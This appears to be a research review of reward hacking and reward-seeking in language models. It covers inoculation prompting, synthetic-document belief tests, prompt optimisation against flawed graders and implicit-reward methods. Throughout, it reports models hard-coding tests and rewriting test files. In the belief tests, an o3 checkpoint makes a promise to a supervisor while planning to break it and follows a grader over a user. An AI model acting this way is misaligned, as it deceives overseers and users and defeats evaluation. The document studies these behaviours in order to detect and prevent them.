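In reinforcement learning, the prompt also changes which responses the model writes. If a behaviour has probability $p$ and earns extra reward, the average update to its log odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A prompt that requests hacking and raises its rate from 1% to 60% increases this value from about 0.01 to 0.24, so the model can learn to hack about 24 times faster at first. The update then disappears only when nearly every response hacks, and by that point the grader has few honest solutions left to reinforce. Inoculation during reinforcement learning could therefore protect the model's default behaviour but still prevent it from learning much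 of the skill that the training was meant to teach.

### Tests with fixed training examples

Wichers and colleagues tried the method in four settings, all with supervised fine-tuning. For reward hacking, they trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, on Python solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. Training with any of the four inoculation prompts led to more correct programs than instructing the model at test time to write a general solution. With two of the prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack. It presumably learned Python syntax and how to answer a question from the examples without learning to cheat by default.

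In the second setting, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and the others always had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. In the best case, telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. The third setting used abusive but persuasive replies from an internet forum, and four of five prompts reduced harassment.

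The fourth setting used the conversations about greatest common divisors, in which the user is always right and the assistant always says so. Telling the model that the user was correct generally reduced sycophancy. Most prompts to praise the user did not, though they reduced praise. This makes sense because praise and agreement are separate behaviours, and a prompt accounts only for the one it describes. Other differences are harder to explain. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was much less effective.

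Wichers and colleagues suggest that, before paying for a training run, developers choose the wording that most strongly produces the behaviour in the untrained model, which agrees with the calculation above. Across the prompts they tried, the correlation between how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour and how much protection it later gave was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the forum replies and 0.57 for both sycophancy and a second model's reward hacking.

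The first reward hacking model doesn't fit this pattern. None of the prompts made it hack before training, so $c$ was effectively zero, but they protected it far better than unrelated instructions such as a ban on writing C#. The calculation predicts the same protection from a request and an irrelevant sentence if neither has an effect before training. The equal split between $a$ and $c$ must be wrong here, and a prompt whose meaning fits the behaviour probably absorbs more of the learning than one that doesn't. Africa and Holmes cite a finding by Tan and colleagues that suggests the same: meaningless prompts work poorly.

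### Reward hacking in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success under reinforcement learning. Its task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The grader rewards any submission that passes the test, so the model can earn full marks by rewriting the test to accept everything. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the puzzle.

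Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In 1.2% of these solutions, o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer. After this fine-tuning, several models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked more than 96% of the puzzles.

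For inoculation, Khalifa and colleagues added a note to each training prompt that described the loophole and how to use it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time with the note and almost never after it was removed. The researchers conclude that the behaviour depended on the prompt and had not become deeply internalised. However, real puzzle-solving fell early in training and recovered only partly, which is consistent with hacks having replaced honest attempts.

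Other training runs used prohibition prompts, with the flawed grader unchanged. A mild version told the model not to modify the test, and a strict one added that any trick would invalidate the solution. Both held hacking below 20%. The model did not learn to ignore the prohibition, which had been a concern because the grader rewarded violations. This is probably because the model began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, and the prohibition kept hacks too rare for the grader to reinforce often. But the share of puzzles the model really solved settled near 40% under the mild prohibition and fell to zero under the strict one. The fall to zero is hard to explain, since a correct answer still earned full marks. These rates come from runs in which the prohibition was always present, so they don't show how the model would behave without it.

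Two methods that don't rely on instructions did better. Subtracting reward for detected tampering suppressed hacking while honest performance kept improving. Removing o4-mini's hacks from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout and brought real success to about 78%, the best result. Both methods require somebody to recognise the hacks, whereas inoculation is meant for cases where finding them all would take too much work. But the note in Countdown-Code described the exact loophole, so its writer already knew what to look for.

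### Weaker results elsewhere

Zhao and colleagues used inoculation as a comparison in their reinforcement learning experiment with the run_tests() loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B under a system prompt in favour of hacking and tested it under the same four prompts as before. The last column gives the variation they report for the inoculated model.

| System prompt at test | Hacking without inoculation | Hacking after inoculation | Variation (percentage points) |
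|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% | ±10.4 |
| None | 41.8% | 23.3% | ±17.4 |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% | ±11.5 |
| Hacking prohibited | 53.6% | 39.1% | ±14.8 |

Hacking fell under all four prompts, but by amounts not much larger than the variation. Average accuracy was 39.1%, no better than before training, so the model had lost the whole benefit of reinforcement learning, while most of the hacking remained.

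The general method can't explain why inoculation nearly eliminated hacking in one experiment and barely reduced it in the other, because both used reinforcement learning on Qwen models with a loophole in the test. The fairest comparison is with the 23.3%, because Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models by deleting the request without replacing it. Hacking in the Qwen3-4B model was much more common with any of the other system prompts. Those prompts share a formatting instruction that the test with no system prompt leaves out, and if the training prompt also contained it, it may have acted as a reminder. Africa and Holmes report that Dubiński and colleagues found that a sentence similar in form to an inoculation prompt can bring misbehaviour back even if it means the opposite.

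The models also differed in their prior exposure to hacking. In Countdown-Code, earlier fine-tuning had shown the model a few hacks, and the note explained how to do one, so the model could hack almost every puzzle while its hacking could be attributed to the request. The original Qwen3-4B had never exploited the flaw in its task. If it discovered the exploit gradually, it spent longer in the middle range, where $p(1-p)$ is large and each update changes the default most. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A model that can solve most of the puzzles can do that when it isn't asked to cheat, but Qwen3-4B fails more than half of its programming problems.

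Nobody has separated these explanations by changing one factor at a time. Inoculation may also be unusually difficult on this programming task. Zhao and colleagues took the task from Wong, Engels and Nanda. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong's group that also found only partial protection against reward hacking.

The type of behaviour matters too, as Africa and Holmes show by running several tasks on the same three models of about 30 billion parameters. One method they tested, *stratified inoculation*, combines the request with some clean examples so that the improvements can't all be attributed to the request. The table compares the unwanted behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning and after stratified inoculation, under prompts that don't ask for that behaviour.

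| Behaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding test answers | 96.3% to 4.9% | 98.5% to 5.3% | 87.1% to 5.7% |
| Gaming a stated metric (score out of 100) | 78.4 to 16.9 | 80.7 to 17.7 | 44.2 to 31.3 |
| Affirming a user's wrong answer | 29.8% to 17.7% | not tested | 14.9% to 14.7% |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 24.7 to 18.2 | 22.8 to 19.5 | 8.8 to 20.3 |

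Hard-coding almost vanished, while sycophancy in OLMo didn't change and harassment in OLMo more than doubled. Hard-coding is a distinct act that a request can describe completely. Sycophancy is harder to describe, because agreeing with a user who is right looks the same whether or not the model has checked the answer. The sycophancy and harassment rates also started lower, so inoculation had less to remove.

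As predicted, stratified inoculation also made the models more likely to hard-code answers when asked. Before fine-tuning, Qwen hard-coded answers to 32% of problems when the prompt asked it to. Afterwards it did so 76% of the time under the same request or close variants, and OLMo went from 40% to 81%. In a different task, the models trained on reckless sports, financial or medical advice, and putting the request back in the prompt made up to 32% of their answers to general questions misaligned.

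Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English request with a newly invented token. They trained the token to stand for the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the model fixed, used it as the whole inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment so that no user could type it. For Qwen trained on sports advice, the share of misaligned responses under the English request fell from 32% to 0.1%. The method didn't work for sycophancy or harassment. It also only hides the behaviour. An attacker with access to the weights could find ordinary text that brought much of it back in Gemma and about half as much in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

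### Teaching the same message through documents

Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts in every later training run. A developer who could give the model the right belief beforehand wouldn't need that control. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this approach with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe their contents.

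Models that learn to hack tests sometimes also become deceptive or hostile in situations unrelated to programming. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found in 2025 that a training prompt describing hacking as acceptable prevents this wider change, even though the model still hacks. Anthropic has since used this technique, called inoculation, in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure in training Claude Mythos Preview.

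Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, totalling about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, including an article about how AI safety researchers had learned to love it. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with ordinary text, and applied reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with wrong tests. Other copies of the model received the same reinforcement learning without the documents, either with or without an inoculation prompt. Afterwards, every model that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

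The documents changed what the model said it believed. It described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did. But learning to hack left it more misaligned than hacking models that had neither the documents nor the inoculation prompt. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a 0-to-1 misalignment scale that combines ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a violation, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models that had neither. The models with the inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

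The training prompt probably did more than serve as a tag, a role the documents couldn't fill because they were no longer present when the hacking began. All these runs had a system prompt with hints about the available hacks, so the untreated models also had a distinctive training prompt, yet they still became misaligned. An added statement that hacking was acceptable in this case protected the inoculated models.

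Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Pretraining has presumably taught the model that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, and 200 million tokens may be too few to undo that. To test whether documents can create a new association, they wrote another 19,000 describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, the model used consequentialist reasoning much more often, although neither step had much effect by itself. The documents can apparently affect later learning, but not in the way needed for inoculation.

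These results come from one model and one set of problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, whose misalignment tests they used, found no measurable benefit from the inoculation prompt in the models that team trained.

### A prompt that kept honesty from spreading

If a request during training can confine bad behaviour, it may confine good behaviour too. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal in the system prompt, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when others were cheaper, and instructions to keep the goal confidential.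 When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 revealed none of the details of these goals, while the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

They then repeated the fine-tuning on the same conversations, but with a system prompt telling the model to admit factual errors. This time it revealed nothing on two of the four tasks, and on three when it also had an innocent cover story to offer. With the instruction present during training, admitting a mistake could count as obedience, and the honesty no longer carried over to some situations where nobody had asked for it.

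The results from two other prompts don't fit that explanation. One prompt gave the model a broad character of uncompromising honesty, which should also have accounted for the admissions, but it made the model reveal more on two of the four tasks. The other told the model not to admit mistakes. Training then had to overcome the prompt, so the default should have shifted further than usual, but the model revealed more on only one task. The broad character may have spread because it resembles the assistant that the model already plays, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' account of the default. Li and colleagues conclude that such prompts probably need tuning case by case.

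The result is also relevant to ordinary training. Developers often train good behaviour under a system prompt that asks for it in detail, and the model may not show some of that behaviour without the prompt.

### Letting reward change the prompt

Reward can also be used to choose a model's instructions without changing its weights. In *prompt optimisation*, a program searches for the instructions that earn the model the highest score. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) did this with deliberately flawed graders. Qwen3-30B-A3B attempted a batch of tasks under a system prompt, and a stronger model such as GPT-5.2 read the attempts and their scores and proposed a revised prompt. If the revision scored better, it joined a pool of candidates for the next round. In most runs the stronger model was instructed to look for exploits, because it otherwise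 tended not to suggest them.

In one task, Word Chain, the model must link two words through common phrases and then list every reason a link might be invalid. The grader reads the whole response, so a model that criticises its own links lowers its score. Optimisation therefore produced system prompts with lines such as "Do NOT include critique". A person can read and delete such a line, but nobody can do the same with a change to the weights.

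Biddulph and Carroll had another model make the deletions. In Word Chain, the share of responses without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%, and the true reward, which measures what the developers wanted, rose from 0.39 to 0.49. The true reward averages a score for the quality of the chain and a score for whether the response contains honest self-criticism, so these figures imply that chain quality fell only slightly, from about 0.25 to 0.23. The flawed grader's score also fell, as it should.

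The remaining 25% has at least two possible sources. First, other parts of a prompt can encourage a hack without describing it. In a multiple-choice task, one edited prompt still called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model kept copying answers from the script more often than it otherwise would. Second, some of the model's tendencies come from its unchanged weights. In an earlier version of Word Chain, Qwen rarely criticised itself under any system prompt, so the optimised prompt contained no instruction against self-criticism that could be deleted.

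The editing model also has to identify the exploit. When Biddulph and Carroll gave it just a general definition of exploiting the grader, hacking in Word Chain fell only from 47% to 43%, because the editing model didn't classify the ban on critique as an exploit. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as a specific one.

The main drawback is weaker performance. In two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts. One reason is that a prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. Biddulph and Carroll expect developers to combine the two methods. Whatever reinforcement learning stored in the weights would then be as hard to find and delete as before.

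## Attempts to measure the objective behind the outputs

A model that aims to do what its developer wants and a model that aims for the grader's approval behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Developers try to make the grader do this as often as possible, so the better the grader, the less a model's outputs reveal about its aim. Højmark and colleagues mention a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that instead learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. Its answers looked correct on X-rays like those it was trained on.

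Some models write about graders while they reason, but counting these remarks isn't enough to measure the models' objective. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 (copies of the model saved partway through training) mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of a grader. A model can also reason about a grader and then ignore it when it acts.

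Researchers can also look for representations of the grader in a model's activations. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model had been using that representation to score well. The model could still have been using the representation to do what its developers wanted. To find out what a model does when scoring well conflicts with doing what its developers want, researchers have to create situations where the two conflict.

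### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a model might disbelieve the statement or suspect a test, and some of their transcripts show models suspecting a test. One model identified a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another, gpt-5.5, treated a contrast between the grader's coding style and the user's as a test and submitted code in the user's style. Either model would appear not to seek reward, but it may have acted as it did to please whoever was running the test.

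The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning so that the model would believe an authority had a particular preference before it saw any task. The invented documents included screencast scripts, company style guides and the transcript of a staff meeting. They described the preference but never showed a model acting on it, since the model being trained could have imitated the example.

Teaching a model about one authority at a time didn't reveal its objective. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership endorsed the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes may likewise assume that users want the same thing, in which case its change in behaviour doesn't show which of them it is trying to please.

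The solution was to give two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ while the developer prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks, and the measurement is

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the first copy's outputs that use style $f$, and $p_2$ is the second copy's share, so the gap is a difference in log odds. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader rather than the developer, and a negative gap means the reverse. Log odds are useful because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can move only a few percentage points closer to that limit.

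The styles were matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list in a loop or in one compact expression (a *comprehension*). The authorities were the grader, OpenAI's leadership, the users of language models, and a fictional EU law, which was included because it should matter little to a model writing code. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.

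To check the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. In the copy trained to please the grader, for example, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

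The copy trained to please users did worse, and on three of the four sets of tasks it leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy and not the test, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training and this copy had learned its role least well. They may be right, but the same kind of explanation could excuse almost any failed check. The more convincing evidence is that training the copy to please users did shift the measurement towards users.

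### Breaking a promise when the grader approves

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. For each checkpoint, the team fine-tuned 36 copies to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. This growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

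Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because quotation marks don't matter much. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The model then had to finish a coding task with a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and broke it.

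| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, even though it had learned that its developer's leadership wanted honesty. In one hand-picked transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and made the promise while planning to break it. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

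Neither column shows how often the original checkpoints broke the promise. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. In the late checkpoint, the documents about a grader that rewards completion left the rate close to its starting point, possibly because this checkpoint already acted as if completion was what counted and the documents added little new information. But the documents may have had some effects that raised the rate and others that lowered it, so comparing the two copies is safer than relying on either rate alone.

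As a different check, Højmark and colleagues applied the same procedure to two models that had learned to hack and to the unmodified versions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference on comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

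The documents did not mention editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests would not lead a model to follow a grader's preference for comprehensions. Training on one exploit therefore seems to have left gpt-oss-120b with a broader tendency to do what it predicts graders will reward. Prohibiting that exploit by name might not change this tendency. The main figures cover only one style on short, simple tasks, though results for the other two styles moved in the same direction.

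### How much the belief tests can establish

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results describe what reinforcement learning for capabilities produced alone, not the released o3. They also come from a single training run. Later training might have reduced the dependence on the grader, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty, which would make the model look better on most tests without changing its objective.

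The method also changes the model's weights, so the experiment tests a copy trained on 20 million tokens of fiction, although the conclusion is about the original checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They trained one setting five times, with an earlier recipe and a smaller model, and the final rates were all between 82% and 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so runs with no shared documents would probably vary more.

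One possible explanation for the trend is that the late checkpoint was better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The small changes in conflicts that didn't involve the grader are evidence against this, but weaker evidence than they first appear. Better recall would enlarge an existing preference between two authorities, so it would have little effect if a model hardly preferred users to EU law to begin with. The team examined this and several other explanations separately and found none that accounted for the trend.

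*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by vigji (2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, as vigji concludes. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the setup was poor. Even in their own experiments, models that could answer direct questions about the documents often didn't recall them during a task. A large gap is therefore better evidence than a small one. For now, most of the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking comes from o3.

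### Working backwards from outputs to a reward

A reward model begins with people's choices and finds scores that would explain them. The same reasoning can begin with a trained model's outputs and find the reward that would explain how training changed them. Under the idealised formula for reward training, the trained probability of a response is its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

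$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term is the *implicit reward*, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

For the hypothetical behaviour that training raised from 1% to 60% of responses with $\beta = 0.2$, the log ratio is $\log(0.60/0.01)$, or 4.1, for responses with the behaviour and $\log(0.40/0.99)$, or −0.9, for the rest. The difference is 5.0, and multiplying it by 0.2 recovers the 1-point reward gap that produced the change.

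Real training stops early and has side effects, so the implicit reward can differ from what the grader gave. This difference can help developers find unintended effects. In the 17 × 6 example, "Great question!" would have a positive implicit reward, although nobody decided to reward it. The log ratio of a response is a sum of one term per token, so a developer can also see which words training made more likely and where in the response.

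The same calculation works for a system prompt. Comparing one model's probabilities with and without the prompt $s$ gives

$$r_s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s,x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

up to a term that again cancels. A prohibition that divides the odds of the behaviour by 20 has an implicit reward of $-0.2 \times \log 20$, or −0.6 points. Added to the +1 from training, it leaves +0.4, which corresponds to the rate of 7% under the prohibition. On these inputs, the prohibition has the same effect as if the developer had trained the model with a much smaller reward for the behaviour.

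Because of that equivalence, any change in a model's outputs has an implicit reward, whatever caused it, so the measure cannot distinguish a habit from a reward-seeking strategy that produces the same outputs. It becomes informative when recalculated in a new context. For instance, the three accounts of what training produces predict different values once the model learns whether anybody enforces the prohibition. The calculation requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs. Measuring the effect of training also requires the starting model's probabilities, which companies rarely release.

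### Putting a reward into words

An implicit reward is a number for each response, and a developer with a million of them still doesn't know what training favoured. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a program, Obj-Disco, that translates a reward into a short list of objectives in plain English, such as conciseness for summaries. It assumes that a few weighted objectives can approximate the reward:

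$$r_\phi(x,y) \approx C\big(\hat r_1(x,y), \dots, \hat r_k(x,y)\big)$$

Each $\hat r_i$ scores a response from 0 to 1 on one objective, and $C$ is a simple function, such as a weighted sum, that combines the scores. The score $r_\phi$ comes from the reward model, so Obj-Disco needs access to the reward as well as to a series of checkpoints. It does not infer the reward from outputs alone.

The program builds the list one objective at a time. It first finds prompts on which the current list predicts the reward badly. A language model then reads the responses that successive checkpoints gave to those prompts and suggests what has been changing. The program keeps the suggestion that most reduces the prediction error, subject to two checks. Several other language models must reproduce the scores from the written description, and the average score must follow a regular curve over training, such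 as a steady rise or a rise that levels off. If the objective passes, the search continues with what the list still doesn't explain.

When Chen and colleagues planted known objectives, the method captured over 90% of the behaviour that the reward encouraged, and it did about as well on popular open reward models. In a case study of safety training, it repeatedly revealed that the reward also encouraged more permissive discussion of illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. Finding such tendencies may be the method's most practical use, because developers can't prohibit a tendency they don't know about. A company can also audit its own reward signal directly, as OpenAI has done.

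The unexplained remainder of up to 10% could matter a great deal, because a rare exploit may contribute little to the average error and still do serious harm. The checks can also exclude some behaviours. A trick that appears all at once, as the string "dhdhdhdh" did in Karpathy's story, may not follow any of the permitted curves, and some features of a text may be hard to describe in a sentence that other models can apply. The user also decides in advance how many objectives to look for.

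Even a perfect list of what training rewarded would not necessarily describe the trained model's aim. A list for o3's training that read "passes the tests" would have fitted both a model that aimed to write working code and one that aimed to get a high score.

### Changing what each choice earns

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, then test the inference by changing the payoffs and checking whether the choices change accordingly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) applied this method to GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* and compared the effects of prompts and fine-tuning.

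One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. If both cooperate, each gets a reward $R$, and if both defect, each gets a smaller amount $P$. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the largest payoff, $T$, and the cooperator gets the smallest, $S$. The researchers varied these four numbers and asked the model for its choice in every position and its guess about other players.

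Without special instructions, GPT-4o opened by cooperating 97% of the time on average, compared with 30% for people in an earlier experiment. Across six sets of payoffs, the human rate varied from 18% to 43%, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%. Its choices also didn't follow from its own guesses. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it estimated a 63% chance that another player would return its cooperation and a 32% chance that one would cooperate after it defected. Given those estimates, cooperating earns an average of 32 points and defecting earns 39, but GPT-4o cooperated in 94% of sessions.

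Lu and colleagues then changed the system prompt. One version described the model as purely self-interested, and a moral version described it as balancing self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Average behaviour changed somewhat, but cooperation remained high under both prompts and didn't vary with the payoffs in the way either preference implies. GPT-4o already cooperated at almost every opportunity before the change, so high cooperation under the moral prompt is unsurprising. The self-interested prompt is the better test. $T$ is larger than $R$ in every version of the game, so a second player who cares only about points should always defect.

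Lu and colleagues conclude that simple prompts alter surface behaviour but don't give the model the underlying decision rule. However, the prompts were short descriptions of a persona with no formula for weighing the payoffs, and the model had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. The researchers concede that detailed instructions or examples might produce the right choices, but they regard that as writing the rules into the prompt rather than giving the model a preference. The difference may not matter to a developer who only needs the right choices, unless the model faces a game that the instructions don't cover.

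Fine-tuning used 400 worked solutions to the prisoner's dilemma for each of the two characters. The self-interested copy never cooperated as second player after the other player had cooperated, whereas the unmodified model had done so 98% of the time. The moral copy cooperated in that position 89% of the time overall, but only 32% of the time in the version where mutual cooperation paid least. Unlike the prompts, fine-tuning produced choices that sometimes depended on the payoffs as intended.

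It didn't produce a consistent objective either. The self-interested copy always cooperated as first player, even in the version where, by its own stated beliefs, defecting would have earned about 50 points and cooperating 28. The researchers suspect that cooperation was the best opening move in too many of the training examples, which would make this a habit in the report's sense. In a game that wasn't in the training data, one player invests money with another, who can return a share or keep everything. A purely selfish player never returns any, but this copy did 55% of the time. In all three pairs of games that differed only in the reward for keeping everything and the investor's loss, it returned money *more* often when the reward was 90 points than when it was 80.

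Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the choices, which is how economists infer a reward. They assumed that the probability of a choice is proportional to $\exp(u/\lambda)$, where $u$ is its utility and a small $\lambda$ means that choices follow utility closely. One parameter of $u$ was the weight on moral concern. The training examples used a weight of 0 for the self-interested copy and 0.5 for the moral copy. The fitted weights were 0.17 and 0.41, compared with 0.05 for the unmodified model. By this measure, training made the self-interested copy slightly less self-interested, perhaps because the choices in these games can't determine the weight precisely. The researchers treat the fitted values as summaries of behaviour, not as the model's real preferences. The same caution applies to any method of this kind, because the fitting procedure produces an objective whether or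 not the model has one.

Prompts had a larger effect in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly set prices. All the models charged above the competitive level when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, and charged less when it emphasised competition. The price difference between the two prompts was largest for the unmodified GPT-4o and smallest for the moral copy. Fine-tuning had apparently made behaviour less dependent on the prompt, which is useful if the training was right but would make any mistakes in it harder to correct later by prompting.

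Differences in ordinary training could outweigh all of this. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini played the same games without being fine-tuned for them, and their cooperation fell to nearly zero in almost every role.

### Why a trait spreads during training

The methods so far examine a model after some amount of training. Another approach is to measure what makes a trait more common while training is under way. The idealised formula gives the simplest version. Let $T$ now be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $\eta = 1/\beta$ be the influence of the reward. Then

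$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[T] = \operatorname{Cov}(T, r)$$

The trait's frequency rises in proportion to its covariance with the reward, which is how much the two vary together among the responses the model currently writes. In the 17 × 6 example, the covariance between "Great question!" and the score is 0.125. For a trait with frequency $p$ that earns an extra $\Delta$, the covariance is $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is small when the trait is rare.

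Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it on several training setups and models. They want to use such measurements to compare and test the mostly verbal arguments about why some traits become more common.

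*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trick for exploiting one grader earns an extra point in one environment and nothing elsewhere, while working out what the grader rewards earns an extra 0.2 points everywhere. If both are equally common at the start and training uses only the first environment, the trick has five times the advantage. With 100 environments, the trick earns an average of 0.01 points and the general strategy still earns 0.2, twenty times as much. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training has to be before that reasoning dominates. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

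These measurements help a developer decide what to change in the next training run, such as the grader or the mix of tasks. They also matter for prohibitions, because if training is varied enough to favour the general strategy, the model can still look for new exploits even if the developer bans each one as it turns up. But a trait's frequency only describes behaviour, so researchers need something like the belief test to show that the trait they are counting is reward-seeking.

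### Why a reward-seeking model may obey a system prompt

When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Obedience to a system prompt may also depend on what the model believes the grader rewards. If graders in training often checked whether a response followed its prompt, a rule in the prompt is good evidence of what the grader will check, and a reward-seeking model will tend to follow it for that reason.

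This is an inference from the belief tests, not a measurement. None of the four authorities was the writer of a system prompt. However, one of the hand-picked transcripts from Højmark and colleagues shows an instruction conflicting directly with a cue about scoring. A user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint ignored the user's request to satisfy the grader.

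Such cues are common in deployment. A coding assistant may receive a rule against editing tests along with a folder of tests and a request to make them pass. If the model treats the rule as information about scoring, its behaviour will depend on both the rule and the evidence from the folder, so it may follow the rule in one project and break it in the next. A developer who tries the rule in a setting that looks closely supervised will then overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

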